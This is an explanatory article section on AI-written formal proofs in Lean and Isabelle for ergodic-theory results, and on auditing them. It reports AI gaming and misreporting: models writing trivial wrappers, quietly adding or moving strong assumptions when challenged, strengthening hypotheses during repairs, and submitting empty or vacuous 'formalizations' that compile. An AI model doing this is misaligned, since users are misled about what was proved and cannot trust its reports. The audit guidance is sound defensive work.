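By the inequality, W never increases on average, and it equals 1 for a machine that starts in Normal. But whenever the share of failures is at least 0.2%, W is at least e^(0.000295n). Stopping the run the first time this happens after step N shows that

P(the share is at least 0.2% at some step n ≥ N) ≤ e^(−0.000295N).

The bound is about 5% for N = 10,000 and less than 10⁻¹² for N = 100,000. Like the earlier worst-case bound on expected failures, it holds without stationarity or ergodicity, even if an attacker varies the chance of moving from Normal to Degraded, as long as that chance never exceeds 1%.

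### Which of these bounds have formal proofs

The formal proofs are all in Lean.

| Result | Formal proof |
|---|---|
| Maximal inequality | Lean, by Viana Reis, in a fork of Mathlib (December 2025) |
| Calderón's transference principle | Lean, by Felix Pernegger |
| Variation bound for commuting maps | Lean, with *A blueprint for the formalization of norm-variation of multiple ergodic averages* |
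| Single-map variation bound with 2⁶⁸⁸ | A short corollary of the previous row |
| Single-map variation bound with 625 | Apparently none |
| Metastability bounds | Apparently none |
| Inequalities of Bishop and Ivanov | Apparently none |

Gouëzel's Isabelle entry has no file on rates or fluctuations. Avigad and Rute's elementary fluctuation bound would be a good place to start for someone who wants usable numbers. Its proof is half a page long and needs no measure theory beyond the fact that T preserves norms.

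## Filling gaps with AI-written proofs and auditing the result

Isabelle has Kac's formula and Kingman's theorem, which Lean appears to lack, and neither library appears to have Oseledets' theorem. A user who needs a missing theorem can switch to a library that has it, port the proof by hand, or have an AI model write a proof. Models have made the last option much faster, but the user still has to find out whether the formal theorem is the one they wanted. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) calls this a second bottleneck.

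### Switching, porting or using a model

Isabelle usually requires the least work for a claim about return times, long-run averages or growth rates, because Gouëzel's entry covers all three. The Archive of Formal Proofs also maintains its entries as Isabelle changes. But a Lean proof cannot use an Isabelle theorem directly. Someone who has already modeled a controller in Lean could state Kingman's theorem there as an explicit hypothesis and cite the Isabelle proof, but no program would check that the two statements agree.

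Moving a proof between Isabelle and Lean is hard because their kernels use different logics and their libraries have different conventions, such as Isabelle's locales and Lean's looser definition of an integrable function. A port therefore usually keeps the idea of a proof and redoes the details.

Porting by hand gives a proof that at least one person understands. If Mathlib accepts it, reviewers will have checked that it is general enough to reuse, and the community will keep it working. But this takes time. Mathlib seems to have gained Birkhoff's theorem about two years after Viana Reis first proved it in Lean. Porting by hand makes more sense for a theorem that many people need than for a lemma about one machine.

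A model can work from an existing proof in Isabelle or Lean. For Kingman's theorem, it could follow Gouëzel's block argument. The user then has to maintain the resulting proof or find somebody who will. Handing it over to Mathlib isn't easy because, according to Ilin, contributors must disclose their use of AI and understand what they submit.

### A week of formalization in August 2026

The variation bound for commuting maps, from the previous section, is the best-documented example in ergodic theory. *A blueprint for the formalization of norm-variation of multiple ergodic averages* is both the plan that the models worked from and a description of the process:

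1. The five mathematicians wrote a first draft of the plan themselves. They chose every statement, the organization of the proof and which results depend on which.
2. They gave the draft to GPT-5.6-Sol-Pro, which filled in routine arguments and computed explicit constants over several rounds of human feedback. Further automated passes checked each argument.
3. They carefully wrote the Lean statements of the two main theorems, and the definitions these use, by hand.
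4. Models wrote virtually everything else in Lean during one week, in many long sessions under human supervision. OpenAI's Codex did most of the work with the model 5.6-terra-ultra, and Anthropic's Claude Code did some of the cleanup with opus-5-high.

Each proof in the plan had to name every result it used, and could use only earlier results, facts already in Mathlib, and two other theorems that already had Lean proofs. Every inequality needed a constant with its own name and an explicit formula, such as max(1, (3s/r)ᵈ), where a paper might say "for some constant C".

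The rule about constants prevents a common mistake. Suppose a lemma should bound the size of Af by C‖f‖, with the same C for every f. If a model writes it as "for every f there is a C", the lemma is nearly worthless, because C can then be chosen as the size of Af divided by ‖f‖. An explicit formula for C shows everything it depends on.

The team also designed the plan and the instructions around known weaknesses of Codex in long tasks. Codex could drift from the target or produce a confusing mass of auxiliary statements and files. It could also avoid the hard part by writing more and more trivial wrappers, which restate a goal without getting closer to a proof.

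Formalization exposed wrong constants in some intermediate propositions, even though automated passes had already checked the written arguments. The errors were minor, and the team corrected them. The model-generated written proofs may still contain small mistakes because nobody has checked them thoroughly by hand. The team accepts this because Lean has checked the formal versions.

Shreyas Srinivas described an attempt without such a plan in *sloplib*, a thread that Buzzard (2026) started on the Lean chat server. Srinivas spent under three hours prompting GPT-5.2 to formalize a famous theorem on the impossibility of consensus in distributed systems. The definitions went well, but the model then added very strong assumptions to important lemmas. When Srinivas objected, it moved the assumptions to other lemmas or changed the definitions. This was a short experiment with an older model, so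 it is weak evidence of what models can prove now, but Lean does not report added assumptions as errors.

When an AI agent translated statements into Lean in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 87.2% of the results compiled, but only 57.7% both compiled and matched the original meaning. Newer models seem to do better. When GPT-5.2 graded two models released after it, a review attributed only 4 of GPT-5.2's 54 rejections to translation errors. Writing the main statement by hand is still worthwhile, since one wrong statement can make a whole project useless.

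### How lean-eval checks solutions

Axiom Prover proved the multiple recurrence theorem on the Lean-eval benchmark, whose method of checking proofs can be copied by a private user. Each problem is stated in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proof. The problems are meant to be hard theorems, preferably with a published informal proof, that need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib's.

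A solver writes the proof in separate files. According to lean-eval's *Submit*, the system copies only those files onto a clean copy of the problem and ignores any changes to the statement or build settings. It then runs *Comparator*, a program from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. Comparator checks that the solution proves the original statement, every declaration in the statement is unchanged, the proof uses only permitted axioms, and the kernel accepts it. Lean-eval also requires a second kernel, NanoDa, to accept the proof, so a bug in only one kernel can't let a false proof through.

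Problems that ask for a definition as well as a proof need more care. Suppose a problem asks whether a conjecture is true by leaving a blank P and requiring a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to P. The intended answer is True or False, but a solver could fill in the conjecture itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this, so according to its documentation such answers must be checked separately, possibly by a person.

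Seed Prover led lean-eval around the start of June 2026, with 45 solved problems. In late November, lean-eval listed Axiom Prover first with 264. That figure may be out of date, because the site already showed it in early September, when a new submission system opened.

The ranking measures only whether a system can prove a given statement, and lean-eval explicitly does not reward readable or reusable code. Solvers with private repositories can withhold their proofs, although the default is to publish them two months after acceptance. A withheld proof of Young's formula shows that a model can prove it, but nobody else can import the proof or repair it after an update.

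### Keeping AI-written proofs working

Lean Pool, the archive that holds a proof of Birkhoff's theorem, uses AI agents to help maintain its projects. When a new version of Lean or Mathlib appears, the archive's software builds every project, assigns each broken one to an agent and then tests the whole repaired archive. Human maintainers oversee the merge.

After the move to Lean 4.34.0, 97 of 191 projects failed to compile. Repair jobs succeeded for 95 of them, and later work fixed the other two and the remaining problems. But Ilin reports that some repairs strengthened the hypotheses of auxiliary results, including those about measurability and sigma-finiteness. These conditions determine whether an ergodic theorem applies to a given system, so a successful build does not show that every theorem still means what it did before.

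Lean Pool also used a language model to check whether statements matched their descriptions. Only 37 of 69 pairs of reports on the same submission had the same verdict, though the code or the reviewing model may have changed between reports. The review service was no longer running by September 2026, so recent projects may not have had this check.

Lean-eval's solvers reuse more from Lean Pool than from any other outside repository in Ilin's comparison, which is another reason to search it first.

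### An audit in order

A file can compile without proving anything. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system whose first five "formalizations" were empty files, which Lean accepted without errors. Each time the developers added a check, a different defect got past it.

Suppose a model has produced Kac's formula for Lean, with this definition and statement:

```lean
noncomputable def returnTime {Ω : Type*} (T : Ω → Ω)
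    (A : Set Ω) (x : Ω) : ℕ :=
  sInf {n | 0 < n ∧ T^[n] x ∈ A}

theorem kac {Ω : Type*} [MeasurableSpace Ω] {μ : Measure Ω}
    [IsProbabilityMeasure μ] {T : Ω → Ω} (erg : Ergodic T μ)
    {A : Set Ω} (hA : MeasurableSet A) (pos : μ A ≠ 0) :
    (∫⁻ x in A, (returnTime T A x : ℝ≥0∞) ∂μ) = 1
```

`sInf` gives the smallest number in the set, so `returnTime` is the return time from the section on recurrence. Dividing the integral by μ(A) gives the mean return time.

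**An audit should include reading the final statement.** If the last line had `≤ 1` instead of `= 1`, the theorem would still be true, but it would prove only that failures of the three-state machine are at most 911 steps apart on average. Someone who needs failures to be rare needs to know that they are at least 911 steps apart on average. The audit should also check that there is a theorem at all. In February 2026, David Loeffler looked for the Jacobi transformation law in a repository whose author claimed to have formalized it, and found a definition of the statement with no proof.

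**The audit should cover every new definition that the theorem statement uses**, directly or indirectly, but not those that appear only inside proofs. *Beyond Correctness* records a model defining "congruent number" as `True`. A one-character change to the Lean code for the machine's long-run average would be harder to notice. If `instance : MeasurableSpace Mode := ⊤` had `⊥` in place of `⊤`, only the empty set and the whole space would be measurable, and every map would count as ergodic. Lean would also give the event "the run starts in Failed" a measure of 1, so no measure could satisfy the hypothesis that this event has measure 1/911, and the theorem would never apply.

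The command `#print axioms kac` checks the proof for placeholders and added axioms. It should list nothing beyond `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. It catches a `sorry` hidden in an auxiliary definition, which got past the checks in *Beyond Correctness*, and a proof that adds Birkhoff's theorem as an axiom. A file from an untrusted source should go through Comparator before it is compiled any other way, because compiling a Lean file can run code that tampers with the statement.

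**Checking for junk values.** Like Gouëzel's version, `returnTime` is 0 for a point that never returns. This is harmless in `kac`, since almost every point of A returns. But if a specification put an upper limit on the mean return time and used Lean's ordinary integral `∫` instead of `∫⁻`, the repair queue would satisfy it, because `∫` would give 0 for its infinite mean. Subtraction of natural numbers can cause a similar problem. Lean sets 3 − 5 to 0, so a requirement that stock minus demand never be negative holds for every machine.

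**Applying the theorem to the three-state machine** shows that a system of the intended kind can meet the hypotheses. Suppose the model had assumed that return times to A are bounded above, which makes the formula easier to prove. The theorem would then apply to a machine with a fixed cycle but not to the three-state machine, which can stay in Normal for any number of steps. With the correct hypotheses, the result for Failed should be 911, which agrees with the linear equations in the section on recurrence. Since proving ergodicity takes some work, a user might first try a machine that alternates between Busy and Idle, where the return time is always 2.

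Another check is to apply the theorem to the stuck machine, each copy of which either always fails or never does. Suppose someone asks for a proof that a machine spends 1/911 of its time in Failed, and the model proves that the *expected* share of time is 1/911. The theorem looks right, works for the three-state machine and passes every earlier step if the reader misses the extra integral. But it also holds for the stuck machine, where the claim about a single run is false, so it cannot prove that claim.

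**Rebuilding on a current version** catches proofs that no longer compile. The repairs should be audited again in case somebody has strengthened a hypothesis. Even an unchanged statement can change meaning when a library definition changes, as happened when Mathlib corrected its definition of pushforward. Lean-eval tests its problems on several versions of Lean, but *Lean Eval* notes that these tests do not compare the statements' meanings across versions.

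Software can do parts of this. *ProofVMM* (2026) surveys several tools, including one that translates formal statements back into ordinary language so that a reader can notice differences. In *Beyond Compilation*, a language model's judgments of faithfulness agreed with human ones 91.5% of the time. That rate is high enough for finding many errors in a large collection, but too low for approving a single safety claim. The system described in *LeanFlow* (2026), which formalizes whole documents, still relies on experts to confirm that statements match their sources.

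### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians disagree about whether to build large libraries from proofs like these. In February 2026, Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, asked what would go wrong if AI models wrote and maintained a fork of Mathlib. Buzzard wanted one because models cannot work on problems that cannot yet be stated in Lean, and people were adding the necessary definitions slowly.

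The case for such a library has since become stronger. In September 2026, Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Buzzard concluded that AI-written formalizations "are now robust enough to be built upon". According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool. Reading all of it would have taken years, and the kernel had already checked every step. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, supports merging AI-written proofs without human review because reviewers could then spend their time on curated libraries such as Mathlib.

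In Buzzard's thread, Joseph Myers suspected that AI-written developments are ten times too long at every level, from single proofs to whole theories, which would make the excess multiply from one level to the next. Others were more worried about definitions. Buzzard thought that people could check the important ones fairly quickly, but Chris Henson reported spending significant effort on every definition AI was involved in. Srinivas feared that there would be too many poorly connected definitions and that people would lose the skill needed to recognize good ones.

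Tau Ceti, the AI-written library built on Mathlib, is meant to address some of these objections. People write and review its plans, and models write the code and review it against rubrics that people control. Its documentation calls AI-formalized definitions "a priori, untrustworthy". The project hopes these definitions will become more trustworthy as models prove more theorems about them, since a wrong definition should eventually conflict with known mathematics.

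The objections are weaker for a single safety claim, because its statement may depend on only a handful of new definitions, which one person can read in an afternoon without looking at the proof. A library with thousands of new definitions is harder to check, and heavy use will not expose every mistake in them. Even in Mathlib, the old definition of the pushforward passed human review with a flaw in it.
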